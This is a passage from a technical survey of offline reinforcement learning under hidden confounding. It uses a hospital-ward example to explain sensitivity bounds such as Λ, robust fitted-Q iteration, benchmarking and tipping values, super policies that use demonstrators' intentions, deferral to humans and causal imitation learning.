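Suppose a patient on the ward faces the same decision on several days, with a fresh cue each day, and must survive each day to reach the next. The daily probability of surviving treatment, estimated from the log, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.825. Without the factors 1.5 and 0.5, the calculation gives the correct probability, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

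The true transition probabilities are unknown, but Λ limits how far they can be from the observed ones. *Robust fitted-Q iteration* looks for the policy with the highest value under the least favourable probabilities within those limits:

1. Estimate how often the demonstrators took each action in each state.
2. Start with the last decision. For each record, add the reward to the highest worst-case value available in the next state, which is zero if no decisions remain.
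3. For each action, use regression to estimate the cut-off in each state below which the worst 1 / (1 + Λ) share of these totals lies.
4. Give extra weight to totals below the cut-off, as in the formula for a single decision, and fit a regression that predicts the result from the state and action. Its predictions are the actions' worst-case values.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest worst-case value. Then move back one decision and repeat from step 2.

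To evaluate a fixed policy instead, the analyst uses that policy's actions in steps 2 and 5. The worst case has an explicit formula, so the analyst does not have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every state and action. The method therefore works with continuous states and ordinary regression software.

At Λ = 3, the lowest possible chance of surviving treatment on the ward's last day is 0.65. For a patient treated the day before, survival therefore has a value of 0.65 and death a value of 0. The formula gives (2/3)(0.825 × 0.65) + (1/3)(0.3 × 0.65) = 0.423, a lower bound on the chance of surviving both days. The table shows the figures for treating everyone over more days.

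| Days | Informed doctors | Estimate from the logs | Actual survival | Range at Λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.750 | 0.650 to 0.883 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.681 | 0.563 | 0.423 to 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.382 | 0.237 | 0.116 to 0.538 |

The estimate is 10% too high after one day and 61% too high after five days. After five days, the highest possible survival rate is also more than four times the lowest.

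Errors in the estimated cut-offs would also build up from step to step, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that makes the result much less sensitive to them. In a simulation with 25 measurements per state and Λ = 15, the mean squared error of the worst-case value was 2.7 with the correction and 433 without it. The uncorrected version chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time, and the corrected one almost never did. This test measures how accurately the method computes the worst case for a given Λ and cannot show whether that Λ is right.

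### Sepsis records under the worst case

Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied the method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each patient's treatment was a sequence of up to 11 decisions, each choosing among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The reward was 1 for leaving the hospital, −1 for death and 0 otherwise.

With no allowance for hidden confounding, the learned policy's estimated value was strongly positive for most patients, including those at the 10th percentile. At Λ = 2, the same policy had a slightly negative average worst-case value. For about 1,600 starting states, the worst-case value was −1 or lower, where −1 means certain death. A policy learned with Λ = 2 had a positive average worst-case value, but nearly 1,000 starting states still had values of −1 or lower. At Λ = 3, even the robust policy had mostly negative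 values.

As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, the robust policy also left many more patients untreated and gave fluids alone to far fewer. But the number receiving both fluids and vasopressors rose more than tenfold, so more caution about the data did not always mean milder treatment.

Some of this pessimism probably comes from the method. No patient can score below −1, so estimates below that level must reflect errors in the fitted models. The bounds can also be loose when there are more than two actions, and here there are 25. The results are good evidence that a moderate hidden cue could undo the policy's apparent benefit, but they do not show that the policy would harm patients. Bruns-Smith and Zhou say the study is not a medical analysis.

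They also suggest using the bounds to guide later experiments. Under fresh cues, running a new policy that acts only on the logged state produces unconfounded data. A learning algorithm can then avoid actions whose upper bounds from the old logs are too low. In preliminary simulations, using the bounds improved learning, but starting from the confounded estimates without them was worse than ignoring the logs.

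### One worst case for the whole process

Robust fitted-Q iteration chooses the worst transition probabilities separately at each step. If the process is the same every day, this can be too pessimistic, because the worst probabilities for Monday may differ from the worst for Tuesday. Kausik and colleagues therefore look for a single set of transition probabilities that applies at every step and gives the policy its lowest value. On the repeated ward this changes nothing, since the worst case is the same every day. In a test on a grid of 16 cells with eight moves, their lower bound was at least as high as an earlier step-by-step method's from every starting cell, and clearly higher from one of them. This search is computationally harder, so they also provide faster approximations.

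*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) covers processes with no fixed end, such as managing stock in a warehouse. Multiplying importance weights over endless steps is impossible, so the method compares how often the new policy and the demonstrators would be in each state over the long run. These frequencies must balance, with cases entering each state as often as they leave it. The sensitivity model limits the weights in this balance condition, and the bounds are the lowest and highest average rewards that satisfy both the condition and the limits.

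This approach avoids the growing products of weights, but finding the exact bounds is again a hard optimisation problem. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that the approach applies only to small sets of discrete states, and that it evaluates policies but does not learn them. According to Kausik and colleagues, it also relies on a form of the memoryless assumption, so it does not protect against persistent cues in general.

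### Methods that set no limit on the cue

Some methods avoid choosing Λ. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend Manski's reasoning to sequences. In their notation, the lowest possible reward at any step is a. For each action in each state, the lower bound combines two parts:

- In the share of cases where the demonstrator took this action, use the logged reward plus the value of the next state.
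- In the remaining cases, assume the reward a and a move to the worst possible state.

On the repeated ward, this gives a lower bound on the value of treating everyone of 0.4125 after one day, 0.17 after two and 0.01 after five. The bound soon becomes almost uninformative because the method assumes nothing about the strength of the cue. The method still assumes that cues are fresh at each step.

Li and colleagues built the bound into deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from images. They tested it on 12 Atari games, hiding part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator, a trained program. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, they hid the opponent's position and the score. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the logs than they were.

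On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04 across the games. Standard deep Q-learning from the same demonstrations averaged 0.10. In Pong, the new method scored 21.0, the demonstrator 20.8 and the standard method −20.8.

A policy can perform well even when its guaranteed value is low, so these good results are compatible with the weak bound. The games may also have favoured the method, because Li and colleagues chose what to hide by checking what the demonstrator looked at, and some of it, including the Pong opponent's position, was not needed to win. The main comparisons were with versions of standard Q-learning that have no protection against overrating rarely chosen actions, so general caution may explain part of the gain. An opponent's position also carries over from one moment to the next, which violates the fresh-cue assumption.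 The results are therefore practical evidence for the algorithm, but its guarantee does not cover them.

Pace and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, take a less extreme approach. They fit several models that each include a possible hidden cue and are all compatible with the log, then lower an action's estimated value according to how much the models' estimates of it differ. For the ward, a model with no confounding might estimate survival under treatment at 0.825, while one that matches the real ward might estimate it at 0.75. They tested the method on a simulated sepsis task and on hospital records.

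Penalising disagreement among models avoids planning for an implausible worst case, but it protects only against explanations that the set of models includes. If the fitting procedure leads every model to the same simple explanation, the models will agree and the penalty will disappear, even though other explanations also fit the log. The analyst also has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty, and that number has no direct meaning for a doctor, who can at least discuss how much a bedside cue changes the odds of treatment.

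### Combining logs from different populations

Combining records from several places can sometimes determine a value that no single log can determine. In October 2026, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* presented a method for using data from populations that differ from the one where the policy will be used. Its example is a policy for controlling an influenza strain in one region, based on records of the same strain in other regions and of related strains in that region.

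The method relies on an extra measurement that the action does not affect, such as a marker in a patient's blood. It needs data from one source on how results depend on the state, the action and this measurement, and data from another on how common each value of the measurement is in the target population. If treated patients survive 90% of the time with the marker and 60% without it, and 30% of the target population has the marker, the survival rate under treatment in that population will be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69.

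Hidden confounding can distort the survival rates in the first source, so the method corrects them with an instrument, such as a randomly assigned doctor, and needs no Λ. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories in the smaller log, but the bound on this error still grows with the square of the number of decisions.

In place of Λ, the analyst has to justify assuming that particular parts of each population match the target and that the instrument is valid and informative enough. For sequences, the guarantee also requires the models to have specific forms, including normally distributed noise. The experiments used a deliberately simple simulation with known answers, so they do not show how often real records would meet these conditions.

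### Comparisons with the informed demonstrators

For a sequence of decisions, as for a single one, a method can show an improvement over the informed demonstrators only if its lower bound exceeds the mean logged return. This holds whether cues are fresh or persistent. On the repeated ward, the policy of treating everyone meets this condition only if Λ is below 1.14, the same limit as for a single decision. Most of the studies make a different comparison.

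| Work | Hidden cues allowed | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Namkoong and colleagues | One confounded decision | Candidate policies with each other |
| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Fresh at each step | Robust policy with ordinary learned policy |
| Kausik and colleagues, grid test | Fresh at each step | Lower bound with the demonstrators' true value |
| Li and colleagues | Fresh at each step | Scores in actual play, including the demonstrator's |
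| *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Confounders that an instrument can correct for | Best possible policy in the target population |

Namkoong and colleagues mention the demonstrators' performance as one possible threshold for a tipping value, but their simulations use the point where the bounds of two candidate policies meet. In the MIMIC-III study, the clinicians' mean return is the share of patients who left the hospital minus the share who died. Comparing the robust policy's worst-case value with that figure would have shown whether the records supported replacing the clinicians' decisions.

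Kausik and colleagues come closest to the guarantee a hospital would want. In their grid test, they repeatedly adjusted a policy to raise the lower bound on its value, and the bound eventually exceeded the true value of the demonstrators' policy. The demonstrators in that test left a lot of room for improvement, but skilled doctors may leave less.

Li and colleagues' learner outscored the fully informed demonstrator in 7 of the 12 games, but they could find this out only by playing the games. Their lower bound on a policy's value, like Manski's for a single decision, can never exceed the demonstrator's value. To confirm such an improvement, a hospital would have to assume a limit on the hidden cue's influence, find other data or try the policy on patients.

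## How large a hidden influence to allow for

The bounds in the last three sections mostly depend on an assumed limit, usually Λ, and analysts cannot tell from the log whether that limit is right. For example, the ward's records fit doctors who toss a coin (Λ = 1) as well as the actual doctors (Λ = 3). Bruns-Smith and Zhou state that nobody can test such limits on observational data. *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (2018) concludes that analysts must rely on prior knowledge and expertise about the setting.

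### What a wrong Λ costs

Kallus and Zhou's guarantee does not hold if Λ is too small, although the policy may still perform well. Setting Λ too large keeps the guarantee valid, but the method then tends to return the baseline and miss a real improvement.

Both mistakes are possible with the ward's log. If the doctors had no hidden cue, treating everyone would give a survival rate of 0.825, and keeping the doctors' policy would lead to 5 more deaths per 400 patients. On the actual ward, where they did have a cue, replacing their policy leads to 25 more deaths per 400. If these were the only two possibilities, the change would be worth making only if the hospital were more than five-sixths sure that there was no cue.

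Rejecting a good policy is also harder to detect than releasing a harmful one. After a harmful release, survival would fall from 0.8125 to 0.75, and the hospital could notice, but its records would not show the lives that a rejected policy would have saved.

### Comparing a hidden cue with recorded variables

*Benchmarking* uses the recorded variables as a yardstick. Kallus and Zhou recommend it, following work by Hsu and Small from 2013. The analyst takes four steps:

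1. Fit the behaviour policy with all the recorded variables, and calculate each patient's odds of treatment.
2. Drop one variable, refit the policy and recalculate the odds.
3. For each patient, divide the larger odds by the smaller.
4. Repeat for every variable, then ask people who know the setting whether a hidden cue could matter as much as the strongest one.

Suppose a neighbouring ward records blood pressure and pulse:

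| Blood pressure | Pulse | Patients | Treated | Odds of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fast | 160 | 120 | 3 |
| Low | Normal | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Normal | Fast | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Normal | Normal | 160 | 40 | 1/3 |

Without pulse, the model puts all 200 patients with low blood pressure in one group. The doctors treated 140 of them, so the odds of treatment are 2.33. With pulse included, the odds are 3 for the 160 patients with a fast pulse and 1 for the 40 with a normal pulse, so leaving it out changes the odds by factors of 1.29 and 2.33 respectively. The two factors are the same for patients with normal blood pressure. The benchmark for pulse is therefore 1.29 for a typical patient and 2.33 for the most affected patients. Λ has to hold for every patient, so it should be compared with 2.33.

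Dropping both blood pressure and pulse changes the odds for 320 patients by a factor of 3. The two measurements usually agree, so when only one is dropped, the other partly makes up for it. If they always agreed, dropping either one alone would change nothing. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) therefore suggest in *Calibrated sensitivity models* that researchers could also drop similar variables as a group.

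In the hormone-therapy data, Kallus and Zhou dropped variables one at a time and found odds ratios between about 0.8 and 1.2, except for variables such as age, which strongly predicted treatment. They conclude that an analyst who thinks no hidden factor is as informative as age should check a policy's safety up to a Λ of about 1.2. But a ratio of 0.8 is a 1.25-fold change, so covering the whole range requires Λ = 1.25. The choice of Λ also depends heavily on the decision to set age aside.

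McClean and colleagues warn that analysts can abuse such choices by comparing a result only with weak variables to make it look robust. They also point out that the benchmark is an estimate whose sampling error analysts rarely account for. Their alternative limits hidden confounding to a chosen multiple of measured confounding and accounts for sampling error in both the result and the benchmark. A result can look more or less robust under this method than under the usual one.

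Even the phrase "as strong as" is ambiguous. *Quantitative bias analysis in practice* compares software using data on child overweight and adult body mass index. When the hidden variable was assumed to be as strong as the mother's weight, the strongest recorded variable, two programs gave adjusted estimates of 2.14 and 1.94 kg/m², which would support the original finding, and a third gave −0.19 kg/m², which would not.

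Zhang and Small (2018), in *A calibrated sensitivity analysis for matched observational studies*, raise another objection to Hsu and Small's comparison, which is that the worst-case hidden variable follows a deterministic pattern, unlike any ordinary recorded variable. The ward's bounds have a similar mismatch, because they let a cue with the benchmarked influence on treatment also separate patients who will live from those who will die. This makes the bounds cautious, but the hidden influence could still exceed the benchmark. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, note that the true strength of a hidden influence can differ arbitrarily from a benchmarked one, even with unlimited data.

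### When a bedside impression outweighs the chart

Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest that rich health records may explain most medical decisions, and that hidden cues such as a patient's affect (visible mood and manner) may matter less. Experienced clinicians may disagree. In Romero-Brufau and colleagues' study, nurses called a doctor or other provider in 93% of cases when their worry score rose to 2, odds of about 13 to 1. If nurses called a provider for half of all patients with the same vital signs, Λ for that decision would be at least 13, and a benchmark of 1.2 would be far too low. Λ would be higher still if they called for fewer of these patients.

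Recorded variables may also be proxies for the impression. Suppose doctors never look at the pulse. Half of their patients worry them, and they treat 90% of those patients and 10% of the rest. The pulse is fast in 80% of the patients who worry them and in 20% of the others. In the log, the doctors treat 74% of patients with a fast pulse and 26% of those without one. The benchmark for pulse is therefore 2.85, even though pulse doesn't affect their decisions.

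For the 80% of patients whose pulse matches the doctors' impression, the hidden influence is a factor of 3.2, close to the benchmark. But for a patient with a fast pulse who does not worry the doctors, the odds of treatment are 1/9, while the odds estimated from the log are 2.85, so the factor is 25.6. The benchmark is therefore roughly right for most patients but much too low for those whose appearance contradicts the chart, the patients for whom a clinician's judgement adds most.

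If the log did not record the pulse, the factor would be 9 for every patient. Recording the pulse, a useful stand-in, therefore *raises* Λ from 9 to 25.6.

### Rigid rules and average limits

Λ behaves this way because the most extreme patients determine it, however rare they are. A single demonstrator can make it infinite. The observant doctor did not make it infinite for the pooled log, because the coin-flipper saw the same kinds of patient. But suppose one patient in 100 shows signs of an allergy that the log omits, and one specialist sees all these patients and never gives them the drug. Their odds of treatment are zero, so no finite Λ is large enough, and the analyst is left with Manski's bounds for the whole ward.

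Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, instead limit an average, the mean square of the weights that correct importance weighting for a hidden cue. This average is 1 without hidden confounding and rises as the weights spread out. In the pulse example, recording the pulse lowers the average from 2.78 to 2.14, as expected of useful information.

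Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, use a broader family of average measures. In their example, the cue follows a bell curve and changes the log-odds in proportion to its size. A few patients lie far out on the curve, so no finite Λ covers everyone, but the average measure stays finite.

The table applies both kinds of limit to the ward's log. In each row, the limit is just large enough to allow for the cue described. The specialist now treats 2% of the allergic patients, and other patients have a 50% chance of treatment.

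| Hidden cue | Λ | Lowest value of treating everyone, using Λ | Average squared weight | Lowest value, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ward's own cue | 3 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.61 |
| Bell curve, odds × 2.7 per standard deviation | No finite limit | 0.41 | 1.32 | 0.61 |
| Allergy in 1% of patients | 48 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.64 |

The average limit gives a much higher guaranteed value when the extremes are rare. It gives a lower one for the ward's own cue, because it lets patients who died have a weight of 2.25, while Λ = 3 caps every weight at 2. Average limits are most useful when the analyst is worried about rare extremes. Like Λ, the average has to come from outside the log. Ishikawa and colleagues apply average limits to the value of a policy.

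These models still do not cover a rule without exceptions, because they require the doctors to have treated at least some patients of every kind. For such a rule, the analyst can assume an upper limit on the share of patients whom the cue affects, an approach that McClean and colleagues trace to Bonvini and Kennedy. If 1% of patients are affected and the rest are not confounded, the estimated value of treating everyone can be off by at most 0.01. This bound applies only to the average, so a policy that gave the drug to every allergic patient could kill them all and still lower overall survival by no more than one percentage point.

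### Reporting the tipping value

An analyst can also avoid choosing Λ by reporting the tipping value, the Λ at which the conclusion stops holding. On the ward, the conclusion that treating everyone beats the doctors has a tipping value of 1.14. A hidden cue of this strength moves a 50% chance of treatment by only about three percentage points. Clinicians can judge whether a cue could plausibly have that much influence without understanding sensitivity models, and on this ward they would reject the conclusion at once.

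The tipping value should take sampling error into account. With only 400 records, the ward's log does not establish an improvement even at Λ = 1, so there is no conclusion for a hidden influence to overturn. Epidemiologists can account for sampling error in a similar way with the E-value, the check Rhee used on the stroke registry. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes calculating one E-value for the estimate and another for the end of its confidence interval nearest to no effect.

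The E-value and Λ measure hidden influence on different scales, so their values are not interchangeable. In the ward's log, the death rate is 0.20 without treatment and 0.175 with it, a ratio R of 1.14. The E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.55, and the tipping Λ is 1.14. The E-value is calculated for a cue that is equally strongly associated with treatment and outcome. Λ limits only the cue's association with treatment, and the cue may determine the outcome completely, so a weaker influence on treatment is enough to overturn the result.

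Readers can sometimes do this kind of check themselves. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, October 2026) presents a method that needs only a published estimate and its confidence interval.

### Training at one value and testing at others

A tipping value describes a policy the analyst already has. To learn a new policy with a robust method, the analyst must choose a value of Λ. Kallus and Zhou propose a *calibration plot* to show the risk of each choice. They train one policy at each of several values of Λ, then calculate each policy's worst-case result at all the other values.

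With "treat no one" as the ward's baseline, the plot has only two lines. Training at any Λ below 1.14 produces a policy that treats everyone. Its worst-case improvement is +0.025 when evaluated at Λ = 1, −0.009 at 1.2 and −0.113 at 2. Training at a higher Λ returns the baseline, whose improvement is zero at every evaluation Λ.

The hormone-therapy records describe many kinds of patient, so the method could find policies between these extremes. The policy that Kallus and Zhou trained at Λ = 1.05 could do much worse than no treatment if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. Training at 1.14 (which matches the ward's tipping value only by coincidence) limited the worst-case harm for true values up to about 1.2 and sacrificed little performance if confounding was weaker.

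All the figures in a calibration plot come from the confounded log. They show what would follow from each value of Λ, but the analyst still has to decide which values are plausible.

### A lower bound from a randomised trial

A randomised trial can rule out values of Λ that are too small. De Bartolomeis and colleagues estimate a treatment's average effect from the trial and calculate the range of effects that the observational records allow at each Λ. They reject a Λ if the trial estimate falls outside its range by more than sampling error can explain. In large samples, the smallest Λ they cannot reject is a lower bound on the true strength of confounding, at a stated confidence level.

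They applied this to the hormone-therapy data from the Women's Health Initiative. The time since a woman had started the therapy was a strong hidden confounder. The table compares all the women with the subset who had not used the therapy before.

| Women included | Outcome | Tipping value | Lower bound from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stroke | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| All | Coronary heart disease | 1.164 | 1.224 |
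| No earlier users | Stroke | 1.017 | 1.052 |
| No earlier users | Coronary heart disease | 1.017 | 1.009 |

If the lower bound exceeds the tipping value, confounding is strong enough to overturn the observational result. The lower bound exceeded it in every case except heart disease among women with no earlier use. A test for *any* confounding would have flagged that case too.

The lower bounds for all women are also slightly above 1.2, the level up to which Kallus and Zhou's policy seemed safe. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different outcomes, but it suggests that a benchmark of 1.2 left no safety margin.

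The method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics respond equally to treatment in the trial and in ordinary care. If they do not, the difference can look like confounding in the test. The trial also gives no information about the kinds of patients it did not include, and confounding could be much stronger for them.

Even a perfect trial may give a lower bound on Λ far below the true value. On the ward, the drug would add 0.05 to survival in the trial, compared with 0.025 in the log. The two figures are close because survival in the log is too high both with and without treatment, and the errors partly cancel. The lower bound would therefore be only 1.14, while the true Λ is 3. Comparing survival without treatment, which is 0.70 in the trial and 0.80 in the log, gives a better bound of 2, but this requires the trial's patients to have the same underlying risk as the ward's.

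The bound also depends on the size of the trial. If 70 of 100 untreated trial patients survived, the bound from that comparison would be about 1.1 at 95% confidence, even with an unlimited log. If 700 of 1,000 survived, it would be about 1.7. A small trial can therefore show that a chosen Λ is much too low, but not that it is high enough.

### Asking the demonstrators

To set an upper limit, the analyst can ask the demonstrators what they looked at and how much it changed their decisions. It helps to ask without mentioning odds: "Of 100 patients whose charts look the same, you would treat 50. If all 100 also looked the way that worries you most, how many would you treat?" An answer of 75 implies that the odds of treatment rise by a factor of 3, 90 implies 9, 95 implies 19 and 99 implies 99. When the answer is close to 100, a small error in it changes Λ greatly.

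Doctors may not be able to answer accurately, because they cannot easily estimate the influence of a cue they have not noticed or a gut feeling they cannot explain. One doctor's answer may also be far from the pooled Λ.

Interviews can still help the analyst choose which recorded variables to drop in benchmarking, instead of choosing them for convenience. If doctors mention pallor, the analyst can drop haemoglobin and pulse together, because they are the recorded variables most likely to resemble it.

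Demonstrators may also find it easier to describe the direction of a bias than its size. They can say whether they tend to treat the patients who will do best with the drug. If they do, the log-based estimate of the value of treating everyone is too high, and at Λ = 3 the possible range for that value shrinks from 0.65–0.883 to 0.65–0.825. The lower end, on which any guarantee depends, stays the same.

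## Keeping or recovering the demonstrator's information

A doctor's decision is evidence about the hidden cue, which bounds treat only as a source of uncertainty. A policy can use that evidence if the doctor states the decision before anyone carries it out.

### The intended action as an input

On the ward, three-quarters of the patients whom the doctors intend to treat have u = 1, compared with a quarter of those they intend to leave untreated. The two groups therefore respond differently to the drug:

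| Doctor's intention | Survival if followed | Survival if overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.825 | 0.60 |
| Do not treat | 0.80 | 0.675 |

Following the doctor is better in both rows and gives the doctors' own survival rate of 0.8125. The logged rates of 0.825 and 0.80 are misleading as estimates for the whole ward, but they are correct for the patients for whom the doctors made each decision.

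Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate the idea with a casino. Two slot machines pay out at rates that depend on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking, and the same two factors determine which machine a gambler prefers. Each machine pays out 15% of the time when gamblers choose for themselves and 30% of the time when inspectors assign gamblers at random, so neither figure gives a reason to prefer one machine. But gamblers who notice which machine they are about to play and switch to the other win 45% of the time.

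In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard trial-and-error algorithm won about 150 fewer times than the best possible player. The gap fell to about 11 when the algorithm also received the gambler's intention, and to about 1 when it started with the logged payouts as well. The logs already showed what happens when gamblers follow their intentions, so with them the algorithm had to learn only the results of switching.

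A person's intention can be useful even if they are usually wrong. On the second ward, where doctors misread the cue, survival was 0.6375. Doing the opposite of what those doctors intend would raise it to 0.8125.

### Super policies

Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call a policy of this kind a *super policy*. For a logged state s and an intended action a′, the best super policy chooses the action a with the highest

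average reward that a would bring in cases with state s where the demonstrator intends a′.

The best super policy does at least as well as the informed demonstrators and at least as well as the best policy based on the logged state alone, because copying every intention and ignoring every intention are both super policies. This guarantee applies to the true best super policy, and one estimated from limited data can fall short of it.

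In Wang and colleagues' small example, the demonstrator knows a hidden cue perfectly but responds to it correctly in only one of two equally common states. The demonstrator earns 0.6 on average, and the best policy that doesn't see the demonstrator's choice earns 0.4. The super policy sees that choice, follows it in one state, does the opposite in the other, and earns 1.0. If the choice is unrelated to the cue, the super policy earns 0.4, the same as the best policy that doesn't see the choice.

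With two actions, a super policy has four options in each logged state: follow the demonstrator's intention, reverse it, always treat, or never treat. Within a single state, it can therefore beat both the demonstrators and every ordinary policy only by reversing. Wang and colleagues state that reversing is also necessary to beat both overall, but that is not true when there are several states.

The observant doctor and the coin-flipper are a counterexample. If the log names the doctor, a policy can treat the name as part of the state. It can then follow the observant doctor, whose patients survive at a rate of 0.90, and treat all of the coin-flipper's patients, which gives them a survival rate of 0.75. Overall survival is 0.825, compared with 0.8125 for the doctors and 0.75 for treating everyone, the best policy that doesn't use the doctors' intentions. This policy saves 5 more patients in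 every 400 than the doctors do, without reversing anyone. If the log omitted the names, the best super policy would be to follow both doctors, so survival would be no higher than theirs.

### Finding the value of overriding a decision

An ordinary log contains no overridden decisions, so it does not show the right-hand column of the ward's table. With two actions, a randomised trial on similar patients can supply the missing figures:

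value of action a for those intended for the other action = [ value of a for everyone − share intended for a × their logged average ] / share intended for the other action

Treating everyone in a trial would give a survival rate of 0.75. For the patients whom the doctors would leave untreated, the survival rate with treatment is therefore (0.75 − 0.5 × 0.825) / 0.5 = 0.675. With three or more actions, the calculation gives only an action's average value across all patients for whom the doctors would choose a different action.

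Bareinboim and colleagues propose a more general solution: record the intention first, then randomise the action among cases with the same intention. This works for any number of actions, but it can be harmful. On the ward, an experiment would need about 190 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.80 and 0.675. We would expect overriding the doctors for 190 patients to cause about 24 extra deaths. Such an experiment is defensible only where there is real doubt about whether the doctors are right.

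A sensitivity model gives bounds even without a trial or an experiment. At Λ = 3, the earlier range for treating the patients the doctors left untreated corresponds to a survival rate between 0.475 and 0.942. When the doctors intend to treat, overriding them gives a survival rate between 0.40 and 0.933. Each range includes the survival rate from following the doctors, so the log does not justify overriding them in either case.

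An analyst can turn this into a safe rule, which is to follow the doctor unless the lowest possible value of overriding exceeds the logged value of following. Unlike a policy based only on the logged state, this rule can fall back on the doctor's decision, and it does no worse than the *informed* doctors if Λ is large enough and the analyst accounts for sampling error.

Wang and colleagues' own method uses proxy variables instead, which are explained below.

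### When demonstrators leave or change

A super policy needs someone to state an intended action at every decision, so it cannot replace the ward's doctors or save much of their time. Wang and colleagues suggest uses where a person is present anyway, such as deep brain stimulation, in which patients can decide when to switch the device on. Patients know how they feel, and the machine can analyse recordings of their brain activity.

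The intention must also keep the meaning it had in the logs. Suppose a hospital installs the reversing policy on the second ward, and the doctors there then learn to read the cue correctly. Reversing their intentions would now give a survival rate of 0.6375, compared with 0.8125 for following them, which is 70 more deaths per 400 patients. The hospital would have to monitor outcomes to detect the change, because the doctors intend to treat half the patients in both cases.

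Doctors may also think less carefully about an intention if they expect software to correct it, or exaggerate it if the software often overrules them. A policy that mostly follows the doctors is less exposed to such changes than one that often overrules them, but it still loses value if their judgement gets worse.

In a sequence of decisions, Wang and colleagues' policy keeps a record of both the actions the demonstrator intended and the actions taken. The earlier intentions matter because each is further evidence about the hidden cue. This demands more of the demonstrator, who has to keep stating intentions after the policy has overridden earlier ones.

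### Sending only some cases to people

*Deferral* saves staff time by deciding from the logged state alone whether a person or an algorithm should handle a case. Gao and Yin learn this routing rule together with the algorithm's treatment rule. If φ is the probability of sending a case to a person, the value of the team is

average over cases of [ φ × (demonstrators' reward − cost of their time) + (1 − φ) × algorithm's reward ].

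The log records the demonstrators' reward directly, so only the algorithm's part needs a worst-case bound. If the doctors' time costs nothing, the method sends all the ward's patients to them at Λ = 3, like the similar method described earlier.

Gao and Yin compare the finished team with a chosen baseline policy and with the demonstrators working alone. The second comparison counts saved time as an improvement. Suppose a doctor's decision has a cost equivalent to 0.2 in survival. The doctors' value is then 0.6125. Treating everyone has a value of at least 0.65, so it has a guaranteed advantage of 0.0375, even though it causes more deaths. A hospital that wants a guarantee about survival should set the cost to zero in that comparison.

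A personalised version sends cases to particular people and allows a different Λ for each. This helps with the coin-flipper, whose Λ is 1. At that value, the coin-flipper's records correctly show that treating all of these patients gives a survival rate of 0.75, compared with 0.725 under the coin-flipper. If the analyst used the pooled Λ of 3 instead, the lowest possible survival rate from treating them all would be 0.50, and the coin-flipper would keep making the decisions. But the case for replacing the coin-flipper is fragile, because it fails if the coin-flipper's true Λ could be above 1.2. The method also doesn't limit caseloads, so it would send everyone to the observant doctor, who may not have time for twice as many patients.

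Gao and Yin tested the method on home-credit applications and on records from the International Stroke Trial. In each test, they simulated three decision-makers, two with very little hidden information (Λ of about 1.1) and one with more (about 2.7). Personalised routing did best when the assumed limits were correct. Overly large limits reduced the gains but did not eliminate them.

These tests favour deferral because the simulated cue revealed which action was better and the decision-makers tended to choose that action. Another test used the judgements of five real people who had labelled sentences as scientific or not. The team again did best, but Gao and Yin simulated the rewards and created the confounding by deleting records.

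### When a copy without the cue is good enough

Sometimes no person will be available, and the policy has to work without the cue. Zhang and colleagues give a test for whether a policy that imitates the demonstrators can match their average reward, even if the logs do not contain the reward. The analyst draws a diagram of which variables influence which, then removes the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between action and outcome comes from common causes. If some set of variables available to the policy blocks all these connections, copying the demonstrators' action frequencies given those variables achieves the same average reward.

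If no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that a clone will match the demonstrator. In the example of drones filming a highway, the tail light affects both the driver's acceleration and the reward, and nothing in the footage blocks that connection. A clone may still do well in a particular case. For example, in the version of the ward example where the cue shows only how ill a patient is, the clone matches the doctors even though the test fails.

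The analyst can determine whether any set of variables works by testing only the set of all available variables that directly or indirectly influence the action or the outcome. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove this in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*.

A log can also make up for a missing cue by recording what causes it. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), a driver reacts to car horns, but the training data have no sound. The horns depend on the positions of the surrounding cars. With cameras facing forwards, backwards and sideways, an imitating policy can infer when a horn would sound and earn the driver's full reward of 1. Without the side camera, no policy earns more than 0.5 on average.

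When there are several decisions, testing each one separately is not enough, because a demonstrator's later choice may work well only if it follows an earlier choice based on the hidden cue. The copy's earlier choice will lack that connection to the cue. Kumor and colleagues therefore start with the last decision, replace the demonstrator's rule with the copy's, and then test the decision before it. An early decision that fails the test is acceptable if later decisions make it irrelevant to the outcome.

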